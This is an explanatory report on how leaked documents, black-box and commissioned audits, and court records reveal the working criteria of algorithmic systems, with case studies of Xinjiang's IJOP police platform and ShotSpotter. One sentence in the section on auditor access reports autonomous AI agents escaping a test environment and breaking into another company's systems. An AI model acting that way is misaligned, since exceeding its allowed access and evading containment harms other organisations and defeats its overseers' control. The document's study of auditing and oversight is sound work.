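# Leaked Internal Documents and External Audits as Evidence of How Algorithmic Systems Decide

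## How outsiders learn what an algorithmic system does

Police forces, welfare offices, employers and online platforms use algorithmic systems to decide whom to investigate, whose claims to check, which applicants to interview and which posts to show. Such a system includes software that scores, ranks or filters people or what they write, and the staff and instructions around it. In some systems, programmers write the rules one by one. In others, a machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The organisations running these systems seldom publish the details, usually citing trade secrets, privacy or the worry that people who know the rules will get round them. Outsiders have had to work out the rules from leaked papers, tests, official statements and records released under court order, and these sources often disagree.

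Outsiders want to learn a system's operating criteria, which are the inputs, rules, thresholds and human instructions that actually determine its decisions in use. A threshold is the score at which the system, or the person using it, takes an action. An input may be a proxy, which stands in for another characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

The law can also require a firm to explain how an automated decision was actually made. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting ruling, a firm must give a person in that position a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that is clear enough for them to understand which personal data were used in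 the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet that duty.

### Four layers of one system

Describing a system at four layers is helpful because a statement that is true of one layer can be false of the next. One example is a hypothetical benefit office that looks for fraudulent claims.

According to the office's manual, software gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, staff check every claim that scores 70 or more, and payments continue during the check.

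The software contains the rule as coded or learned. The model learned from old investigations, and because investigators used to look hard at people who moved house a lot, a recent change of address now adds 15 points. The manual's instructions left out missing payslips by mistake, so a programmer chose to count them as undeclared income.

The office has three investigators and too many flagged claims for them to review, so they open only the files that the system scores above 85. Their supervisor has told them by email to stop each payment before asking questions.

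Last are the results for people. Tenants on short leases lose several weeks' money, and most of them turn out to have owed nothing.

According to the manual, this office checks everyone who scores 70, but the investigators' files show that it doesn't. A press officer who quotes the manual is not lying. A researcher who feeds made-up claims into the software could discover the effect of changing an address without ever learning about the 85 or the email.

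Gaps of this sort turn up in real systems. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that programmers "routinely change the substance of rules" when they turn them into code, and gave Colorado's public benefits system as an example. Automation can also influence the policies themselves. She cites an account from Massachusetts of technology specialists who talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard to automate. Some gaps are tiny. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes how researchers coded the French rules on family benefits from scratch and compared the result with an existing public simulator. The simulator's programmers had missed one exception, which exempts families with a single child in overseas territories from an income cap.

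A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows all four layers. Staff there decide which calls merit an investigation, and software gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. The written policy made an investigation "mandatory" if a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated only 66% of the cases that their screens labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. For families, the share of investigated referrals that the county accepted for services rose from 18% to 21% after the tool was introduced, but this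 is a weak measure of whether children were better off.

A later trial in another US county measured that last layer properly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child-protection teams a similar score for a random selection of reported families, then linked the cases to hospital records. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions. Injury-related hospital admissions among the children fell by 21%, although the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Nobody could have learned this from the model's code or the instructions to staff.

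The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) instead lists three kinds of evidence that a regulator needs: policies, processes and outcomes. Its "outcomes" include both the algorithm's behaviour and what happens to users. Allegheny is a good reason to keep those separate, since staff there decided whether to follow the algorithm's score and often overruled it.

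### Who chooses what outsiders see

A leak is internal material that becomes public without the organisation's permission, through an insider or by accident. An insider or chance determines what comes out, and journalists then select from it, so leaks are a biased sample of what the organisation holds. Most leaks consist of manuals, memos and slides, so they usually reveal written rules, including rules never meant for the public. Some also reveal a coded rule and some of its effects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recall that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. A whistleblower made both the weighting and the finding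 public in 2021.

An external audit is an examination of a system by people outside the organisation that runs it. In a black-box test, the form of audit with the least access, auditors use only the system's inputs and outputs and see no code or documents. They may write programs that pose as users (sock puppets), collect pages automatically, or ask volunteers to record what a platform shows them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of empirical audits of platforms infer behaviour from outputs. The auditors choose what to examine, within the limits of what the service lets a user do. Such tests usually provide evidence about the system's coded or learned rule, and sometimes about the results for people, but they cannot identify the exact rule because different rules can produce the same outputs.

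Cen and Alur compare a black-box test to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. They say one advantage is that the answers are sure to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the organisation passes on the real answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used 1,500 small models to simulate a developer who reports the system's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the models' internal workings was decisive in detecting this.

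In an inside-access audit, auditors may have access to internal documents, data, code or staff. They can in principle examine every layer, but in practice they see only what the organisation agrees, or is legally obliged, to open. "Access" can also mean different things. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates access to a model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who has only the training data cannot tell how the finished model behaves, since developers can build many different models from the same data.

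Even auditors working inside a company may see little. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report.

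A commissioned audit is an external audit that the examined organisation chooses and pays for. It may overlap with the previous kind, because organisations often give auditors they hire considerable access. The organisation also generally sets the scope and often decides whether anyone else can read the result. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) write that most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The contract determines which layer the audit examines, typically the written policies or the software's performance on an agreed test.

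Auditors can criticize a company even when it is paying them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' 89-page final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions significant setbacks for civil rights. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts the episode and criticizes the lack of any obligation for Facebook to act on the findings.

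Official disclosure is what an organisation publishes about its own system, voluntarily or because a law requires it. The organisation chooses what to include, except where the law prescribes it, and usually describes the written rule or outlines the coded one. When X (formerly Twitter) released part of the code of its recommendation system, the code showed, according to Cen and Alur, that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed. The release lacked the model's learned numerical weights, and without them nobody could work out its precise behaviour.

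The remaining kind is the compelled record, a document or testimony produced under legal force, such as a subpoena, a lawsuit or a records request. A judge, regulator or requester decides what to ask for, the organisation searches its own files, and the two sides may then argue over secrecy. Under the European ruling on credit scores, a firm that claims a trade secret must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Compelled records can cover any layer, depending on the request. *Access Denied* (2025) cites an audit of the US Immigration and Customs Enforcement risk tool, for which Koulish and Evans got data on individual cases through court orders. Legal force does not help, however, when no record exists. In 2008 Citron found that the automated benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision.

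### Why "audit" covers such different work

People who write about audits commonly sort them by the auditor's tie to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines its own system; in a second-party audit, a contractor does; in a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field with 152 respondents, uses these definitions and gives the news organisation ProPublica as an example of a third party. ProPublica analysed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants.

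Writers use these labels differently. If a company hires an outside firm to audit its software, that is a second-party audit under the definitions just given. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow an older convention, in which the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public body checking software it is buying. They count an ostensibly independent firm hired to do the audit as a third party, and add that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. Cen and Alur would call the hired firm an "external" auditor. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, would call it "internal" because a contract exists. They also class the auditors required by the EU's Digital Services Act as internal, while the German Marshall Fund describes the same law's audits as third-party.

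The term "third-party" suggests that an audit is independent. The hiring-software company pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its own employees had co-written, and researchers objected in an open letter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) states that the audited body pays for most third-party algorithmic audits today. For any particular audit, it is safer to ask who chose the auditor and who paid than to rely on the label.

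*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) treats how much the auditor may see as a second, separate dimension, and proposes reserving the term "third party audit" for outsiders with inside access and "black box audit" for those with no more access than a customer. In practice, more independent auditors tend to have less access. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers behind the 2022 survey, told Marketplace in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the third-party auditors who do publish have the least access.

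Audits differ in what they examine and who gathers the evidence. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it. A tool could pass one of these audits and fail the other. Some auditors run tests themselves, while others, as Lam and colleagues explain, only check evidence that the organisation has assembled. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of forensic DNA software, warns of "audit washing", in which a weak audit lends credibility to a bad system, and argues that this can happen even when auditors satisfy a written standard.

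### The questions for each case

When there are several sources on one system, the place to start is the exact wording of the organisation's public statements. For example, "A human makes the final decision" is a claim about what staff do, so a leaked manual may be evidence against it, but a test of the software is barely relevant.

The next questions are what each source showed, at which layer, and whether the sources agreed. Two sources conflict only if they describe the same layer of the same version of the system. In the invented benefit office, the manual and the investigators' files look contradictory, but both are accurate. A guide from one year and a test from the next may differ because someone changed the software in between.

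An organisation may respond to a finding by denying it, changing the system, dropping the system or doing nothing. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors wanted. The response can also be evidence of how the system works. After the French researchers reported the missing exception in the family-benefits simulator, its code was corrected, which is about as clear a confirmation as an outsider gets.

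## The Xinjiang police platform: leaked bulletins, a dissected app and official denial

Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016 the authorities began detaining huge numbers of them without trial in what officials call education and training centres. Credible estimates put the number held at up to a million. To choose whom to detain, police relied on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and sends officials the names of those it marks as suspicious. China has not let outsiders audit the platform, so they know its criteria only from leaked documents, a copy of the app that police carried, and the accounts of people who worked with the platform or were detained because of it.

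### How the platform works

The platform's data comes from machines and officials. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which the campaigning organisation reverse-engineered the police app, lists cameras with facial recognition, checkpoints, "wifi sniffers" that record the addresses of nearby phones and computers, petrol stations where drivers must swipe an identity card, electricity records and parcel deliveries. Officials also visit homes and log a resident's height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform links all this data to the person's national identity number.

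Software then looks for irregularities. If someone other than the registered owner fills a car's tank, for example, the platform alerts a nearby official. According to Human Rights Watch, much of the system seemed to consist of simple if-then rules like this one.

The alert appears on the official's phone as an "investigative mission". When a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, the official sees the dates and meter reading, goes to ask why, and picks a reason from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The official must also say whether police should investigate further.

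Finally, local security officials decide what to do with the person and report the outcome to their superiors. The app reveals little about this step, which the leaked documents describe in much more detail.

### The China Cables

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published the China Cables, a small set of official Chinese documents, most of them classified. ICIJ says it received the documents through a chain of exiled Uyghurs.

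The longest is a nine-page manual for running the camps, dated November 2017 and approved by Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official. It tells staff to double-lock dormitory doors, to prevent escapes during lessons, meals and toilet breaks, and to hold people for at least a year. Inmates, whom the manual calls students, gain or lose points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline, and the points help determine whether they may contact their families and when they leave. Former detainees' accounts suggest that staff did not always follow the manual, that some people got out in less than a year, and that an instruction to let inmates phone relatives every week was widely ignored.

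The other classified papers are four bulletins from June 2017, in which a command of the regional Communist Party committee told local security chiefs what the platform had found and what to do about it. They deal with whole categories of people. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and 4,341 who had obtained papers from Chinese embassies and consulates. The committee's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a screening of 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app. The platform picked out 40,557 of them, about 2%, who fell into suspect groups and carried many "harmful tags", labels the platform attaches to people.

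Local officials then had to check the people on these lists one by one. If they could not rule out a suspicion of terrorism, they were usually instructed to send the person to "concentrated" training, meaning a camp. ICIJ points out that the China Cables never define terrorism. Officials therefore needed hardly any grounds to lock someone up.

### One week in June 2017

*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) contains the only published tally of what followed from a large batch of flags. Between 19 and 25 June the platform sent officials in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of that same week they had reported these outcomes:

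| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Criminally detained" | 706 | 2.9% |
| Under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not explained | 419 | 1.7% |

ICIJ reports that the 706 people were formally arrested, though the translated bulletin describes them only as "criminally detained". The breakdown by prefecture does not add up in places, so the totals are safer to use.

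Officials locked up two-thirds of the people on the list within days of receiving it. They sent 22 people to a camp for every one they put into the criminal process, so a flag mostly led to detention outside the courts. The label on the 5,508 implies that detention was the expected result and anything else was a delay. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some had phones registered in another name, and others were dead and somebody else was using their papers. Not counting the 5,508 and the unexplained 419, officials had dealt with 18,485 people and detained 89% of them.

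The tally has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared, though the 419 may include some of them. Under the bulletin, public employees could settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee if the check found no problem. The bulletin still criticizes the week's work for "mediocre handling" and calls people who were difficult to check "risks within risks".

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged should be detained. That is a fair reading of this list, but the same rate doesn't apply to everyone the platform screened, because the Zapya screening shows that the platform could discard 98% of a group before officials saw a name. The tally also covers only one week, at the height of the crackdown, in one part of the region.

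The bulletin tells officials to set a person's punishment according to the "harmful weights" of their tags, with harsher treatment for people who have several tags. The leaked documents do not include the weights.

### Taking the police app apart

Human Rights Watch had already described the platform in February 2018, using procurement documents. While looking for more, its researchers found the app that officials use to communicate with the platform. One of the researchers said in an interview that the app was publicly available, so they downloaded it (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

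The organisation then hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, which spent ten days in late 2018 examining the app's reconstructed source code and a working copy with English labels. Nobody logged in or contacted the platform's servers, partly because they had no password and partly to avoid alerting the operators. This was an unusual external audit because the examiners could read code, which a black-box test does not allow, but had no permission, internal data or staff to question.

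Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) grades 24 findings by how strongly the code indicated a human rights violation. It rates three "proven", one "evident", fifteen "assumed" and five "unclear". One of the "unclear" findings concerned code for looking up books. Human Rights Watch had spotted this code and suspected that police were scanning for banned titles, but Cure53 found that nothing else in the app used it. Software often contains code that never runs, so grading the findings helps researchers avoid inferring rules that the system doesn't apply.

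The clearest result was a menu of 36 "person types" to which officials should pay special attention. Some have an obvious connection with security, such as people who know how to make explosives. Many more describe lawful or trivial conduct. The types include people who:

- went on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, without state permission
- collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm"
- gave up their smartphone
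- seldom used their front door or socialised with neighbours
- returned from abroad
- used an abnormal amount of electricity

The app also prompts officials to record any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's connection. Most of the criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the central system "remains largely a black box". The app shows which questions officials had to ask, but not how the platform combined the answers or whether it used anything more advanced than if-then rules. Cure53 could not tell what happened to a report after an official sent it. Without server data, the researchers could not count how many people any rule had affected.

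### A list with reasons

A leaked spreadsheet supplied the missing connection between a rule and a named person. In late 2018, an anonymous source in Xinjiang gave it to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, which passed it to Human Rights Watch in 2020. The file lists the names of over 2,000 people whom officials in part of Aksu prefecture detained between mid-2016 and late 2018 and gives a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two.

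Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a news release about the list, describes the case of "Ms. T", whom officials detained because the platform had flagged "links to sensitive countries". The links were four calls she had received from a foreign number in March 2017, which the list records to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number, and her sister answered. Other entries concern a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil, and a man who had not paid rent on his land.

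The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the people, but it contains no allegation that any of them committed or planned violence. Roughly four in five of that group were related to someone who had shared forbidden material or been detained by police on such grounds. Only about one in five had allegedly downloaded or shared such material themselves.

The three sources overlap a great deal, though not completely.

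| Behaviour | Bulletins (June 2017) | Police app (November 2017 version) | Aksu list (late 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using certain software | Zapya | 51 tools, including Skype and VPNs | Zapya, Skype, VPNs |
| Dropping out of contact | Opening and closing an account three times | Phone, car or identity card "off-grid" | Switching a phone off repeatedly |
| Ties abroad | Foreign nationality, embassy papers | Long trips, links to people abroad | Foreign calls, travel to "sensitive" countries |
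| Religion | Links to "unauthorized imams" | Unofficial imams, unofficial Hajj | Studying the Quran or going on Hajj without permission |

Zapya is not among the app's 51 tools, so a researcher who had only the app would have missed the criterion that the platform had applied to almost 1.9 million people. The Aksu list contains only people whom officials detained, so it cannot be used to work out how many others they flagged but did not detain.

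### Checking that the documents are real

ICIJ relied on document format to authenticate the China Cables. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese papers, said the documents "adhere 100%" to the templates he had seen. Linguists and experts on Xinjiang also judged them authentic, and former detainees corroborated the contents. Format is useful but not conclusive evidence, since someone with a genuine bulletin could copy its layout.

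Human Rights Watch could test the app's origin more rigorously, because every app carries a digital certificate that works as its developer's signature. The police app's signature matched that of another app on a Chinese government website, officially released by Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering. When the police app was developed, that company belonged entirely to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor that built the platform. A person who knew the app also recognised the screenshots.

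The list was a plain spreadsheet with no template or signature to check, so Human Rights Watch compared its contents with outside facts. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as close relatives. Of nearly 200 identity numbers, two appeared on a public blacklist kept by China's Supreme People's Court, about the same rate as for another leaked list, from Karakax county. The researchers found accounts on the messaging service WeChat for 14 of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, and most of the account holders appeared to be Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of published verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found no matches, although that database is far from complete. The source of the list had also sent recordings whose embedded coordinates pointed to a known camp.

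The dates are some evidence against forgery. According to one entry in the spreadsheet, officials detained a man because suspicion "cannot be eliminated", which is almost the wording of Bulletin No. 20. Radio Free Asia had the spreadsheet about a year before ICIJ published the bulletins, so a forger could not have copied the phrase from news coverage of them.

The sources are not fully independent. Human Rights Watch interpreted both the app and the list, and the US government funded both Radio Free Asia and the Open Technology Fund, which paid for Cure53's work. This is a fair objection, but the files came by separate routes, and anyone with the two apps could compare the signatures.

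### The government's account

China at first denied that the camps existed. In October 2018, after satellite images and witnesses had made this hard to maintain, Xinjiang's governor acknowledged "professional vocational training institutions" for people with extremist leanings. When the China Cables came out, the Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the centres taught trainees Mandarin, law and job skills, let them go home regularly and fully guaranteed their personal freedom. It also said there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang for three years.

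According to the manual, inmates may leave only for illness or other special circumstances, with staff accompanying and monitoring them. This contradicts the embassy's account of the official rules for the same centres, and the embassy denied that any such documents existed. In its statement, as ICIJ printed it, the embassy did not address how the platform selects people. CETC and its former subsidiary had not answered Human Rights Watch's letter about the app by the time the 2019 report appeared.

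The United Nations could not inspect the system either. According to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer from a human rights group in Geneva, the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, asked for unrestricted access in September 2018 and had no progress to report three years later. Her office instead reviewed the documents available to it and assessed their credibility. The resulting assessment, OHCHR (2022), concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China firmly opposed its release, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment"*. The assessment is important because an intergovernmental body evaluated the evidence itself, but it was not an audit of the platform.

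### Software or officials?

Experts disagree about how much the platform decided. Mulvenon told ICIJ that it was a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch's researcher thought it was intrusive but "crude and labor-intensive".

Later evidence favours the cruder picture. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reported for the Associated Press on leaked material from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software powered the platform. The material included a copy of the software, which compiled a file on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores often started at 100 points, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur.

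The last of those deductions contradicts the Xinjiang government's statement to the Associated Press that it does not target any ethnicity. It also corrects the impression of neutrality that most of the app's criteria might give on their own. Kang (2025) explains in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* that the leak held more than 20,000 emails and a large database, and that reporters authenticated it by searching phone numbers and comparing it with public records. They also interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang.

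An official who worked with the platform gave Human Rights Watch perhaps the best evidence that people determined the outcome. When the system was new, the official said, the village committee and police would detain anyone a checker labelled suspicious. Arrest quotas followed, and officials began arresting drunkards and people who quarrelled with neighbours. Later, tired and resentful checkers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and filled in the form to make everything look fine. The same kind of alert could therefore lead to detention in a camp one year and no action in another.

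Officials may not have felt free to disagree with the platform. A former government engineer, Nureli Abliz, told the Associated Press that superiors assured officers that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's lists were "absolutely correct". The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities detained some whom they thought disloyal. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County overruled about a third of the alerts that their screens labelled mandatory, but a Xinjiang official who overruled the platform risked being added to the list. Software faults could also affect who was detained. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people categorised as high-risk could go free.

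The platform largely determined who came under suspicion, while Party leaders made detention the default and set quotas. Local officials had some discretion in between, which they used more as the campaign went on. Together, the bulletins, the app and the Aksu list are strong evidence of what the criteria were and that detention was the default, but none of them shows how the tags were weighted. To measure how often the platform was wrong even by its own standards, an auditor would need the central system and the records of people whom officials cleared.

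### The platform since then

Human Rights Watch found government reports of officials using the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. It also found a January 2020 procurement document for a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a separate region of China. CETC built both systems, and they are probably related.

*Hardwired Repression* (2026), published in May by the US research group C4ADS, still describes the Xinjiang platform in the present tense as processing surveillance data. In September, Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) mapped the companies that supply digital surveillance to Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Such records are good evidence of what the state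 buys but don't show which behaviour triggers an alert today, and the bulletins, the app and the Aksu list all date from 2017 and 2018.

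## ShotSpotter: a confidential manual and the audits of its alerts

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that alerts police to gunfire. By 2024, more than 170 police departments in the United States and abroad used it, and American courts had admitted its evidence in hundreds of cases. The company behind it, formerly called ShotSpotter and now SoundThinking, fought in court to keep its instructions to staff secret. Outsiders have still had more evidence to examine than in Xinjiang, because American cities record what officers find when they answer an alert. One auditor found that the system is right 97% of the time and another that it leads police to evidence of a gun crime 9% of the time, figures that can both be correct because they measure different things.

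### From a bang to an alert

The clearest account of the process is *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.’s Gunshot Detection Technology*, which the Policing Project at New York University's law school wrote in 2019. The company fixes microphones to buildings and lampposts, usually 20 to 30 feet up. Software detects "impulsive" sounds, which start and stop suddenly. Guns make them, but so do fireworks, motorcycles, helicopters and building work.

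When at least three sensors pick up the same sound, the system calculates where it came from using the differences in arrival time and the angle of the sound. An algorithm then labels the sound ("gunfire", "helicopter", "construction") and attaches a confidence score. It discards many of the sounds it classifies as helicopters or fireworks.

The remaining sounds go to an employee at the company's Incident Review Center, who plays short clips from several sensors, looks at the waveforms and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to do all this within a minute. In New York, a dispatcher then sends a patrol car. City auditors calculated that in June 2023, on average, the alert came 43 seconds after the sound, the dispatch took another 50 seconds and the drive took three minutes.

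### The reviewers' manual

In January 2023, the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* made public how those employees choose. It describes a confidential 19-page operations manual that a review-centre supervisor, a former police officer, wrote in 2021. Reviewers could overrule the algorithm, and the manual gave them features to consider, including whether the sound had the cadence of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether there was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". If the audio was compelling enough, it could override every other feature. The decision therefore depended on how certain one reviewer was after less than a minute.

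The manual's section "Adopting a New York State of Mind" covers a request from the New York Police Department, which did not want alerts labelled "probable gunfire". Reviewers had to choose between gunfire and not gunfire. Experts told the Associated Press that this pressure could lead reviewers to call a doubtful sound a gunshot. It might also lead them to dismiss doubtful sounds, since a reviewer who has to be certain should do so, and the manual lists removing doubtful alerts as an aim. The text does not show which effect was larger. Pittsburgh's police still receive alerts marked as either probable or confirmed gunfire, so the same sound could produce different alerts in the two cities.

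The best-known figure, that reviewers reverse the algorithm 10% of the time, comes from the company, not the manual. In 2021 ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that reviewers agreed with the algorithm more than 90% of the time. It did not say how many reversals changed "gunshot" to "firework," which spares police a wasted trip, and how many changed "firework" to "gunshot," which sends police out based on what one person heard. The company did not answer when reporters asked whether the ratio still held.

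One reversal became public through a murder case. In 2020, Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with shooting a man inside his car, partly on the basis of ShotSpotter data. The algorithm had labelled the sound a firecracker with 98% confidence but still sent it to a reviewer, who quickly relabelled it a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The company objects that its alert did not lead to the arrest, which came about three months later, and that its forensic reports cover only outdoor gunfire.

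The manual is as much a subpoenaed record as a leak. The Cook County Public Defender's Office says it was the only paperwork the company sent in response to several subpoenas for guidelines and scientific protocols. The company argued for more than a year that the manual was a trade secret, and it had only recently been released from a protective order when reporters obtained it. The company admits it has other "comprehensive training and operational materials", which it keeps confidential.

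### What the company had already told the public

The company had always been open about the fact that people make the final decision. In August 2021, replying to an earlier Associated Press story, SoundThinking stated that humans publish every alert and that the algorithm can act alone only to dismiss sounds. It added that reviewers saw the machine's probability, but that this number did not determine the outcome. The Policing Project had written much the same two years earlier.

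Earlier, at a 2013 court hearing, Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies for the company, said that reviewers dealt with a system known to give false positives "from time to time" because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". Until 2011 the company had left reviewing alerts to local police and dispatchers. Greene said it liked to hire musicians as well as former soldiers and police officers for the work.

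These accounts match the manual on who decides. The manual adds the criteria for deciding, which were looser than a buyer of what the company marketed as a "precision policing system" might have expected. The manual was soon out of date, since the 2021 version let reviewers consider the algorithm's "high confidence", but the company stopped showing them that rating in June 2022.

The company says its data from millions of incidents proves that the reviewers improve on the software. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, co-wrote a 2022 study in which every human listener did worse than a voice-recognition system, and told the Associated Press that ShotSpotter should run a validation test of its own. Max (2023) makes the same demand at length in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*. Max heads the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender's Office,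 so he has a side in these cases, but playing the system known gunshots and known fireworks and counting its mistakes would be an ordinary test.

### The accuracy study the company paid for

The company's claim to be 97% accurate rests on a different method. The company commissioned a consultancy to check the number. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) adds another year. Together they cover almost 943,000 alerts from all the company's clients. They put accuracy at 97.69% for the first three years and 97.63% for 2022. False positives, or alerts when there was no gunfire, made up 0.36% of alerts in both periods.

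An error enters these figures only if a police department reports it, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and don't complain. When a department does report an error, company staff investigate and decide whether it was a false positive, a missed shooting, a shooting wrongly dismissed, a location more than 25 metres out, or no error. Edgeworth obtained the number of alerts, the reported errors and the company's verdicts on them, and compared these with a sample of the monthly scorecards the company sends to clients. Its list of data does not include recordings or police case files.

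Edgeworth recognized part of this problem. Because some departments report far fewer errors than others, it recalculated the results without those that reported the fewest. The lowest accuracy rate for any year was 96.65%. This is a sensible test of whether a few departments that underreport errors raise the average, but it cannot detect underreporting common to all departments. If officers everywhere tend to look around, find nothing and leave without reporting an error, even the most diligent department will report too few.

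ShotSpotter also commissioned the Policing Project's privacy audit. The company paid for the group's time and travel and had given it unrestricted funding since 2018, and the company's chief executive sat on the group's advisory board. The group disclosed all of this, kept control of its text and had free access to the company's policies and staff. The audit did not cover accuracy or the training of reviewers. The audits of accuracy that the company paid for relied on clients' complaints.

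### What Chicago police found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) uses officers' reports to trace what followed 50,176 alerts that sent police out between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of these alerts, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The most common outcome, at 70.5%, was the catch-all code "other police service".

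The count could be too high or too low. The auditors included every homicide, though a few would not have involved guns, and they kept alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates. They acknowledged gaps in the records and concluded that the data might not be enough to judge whether ShotSpotter was worth its cost.

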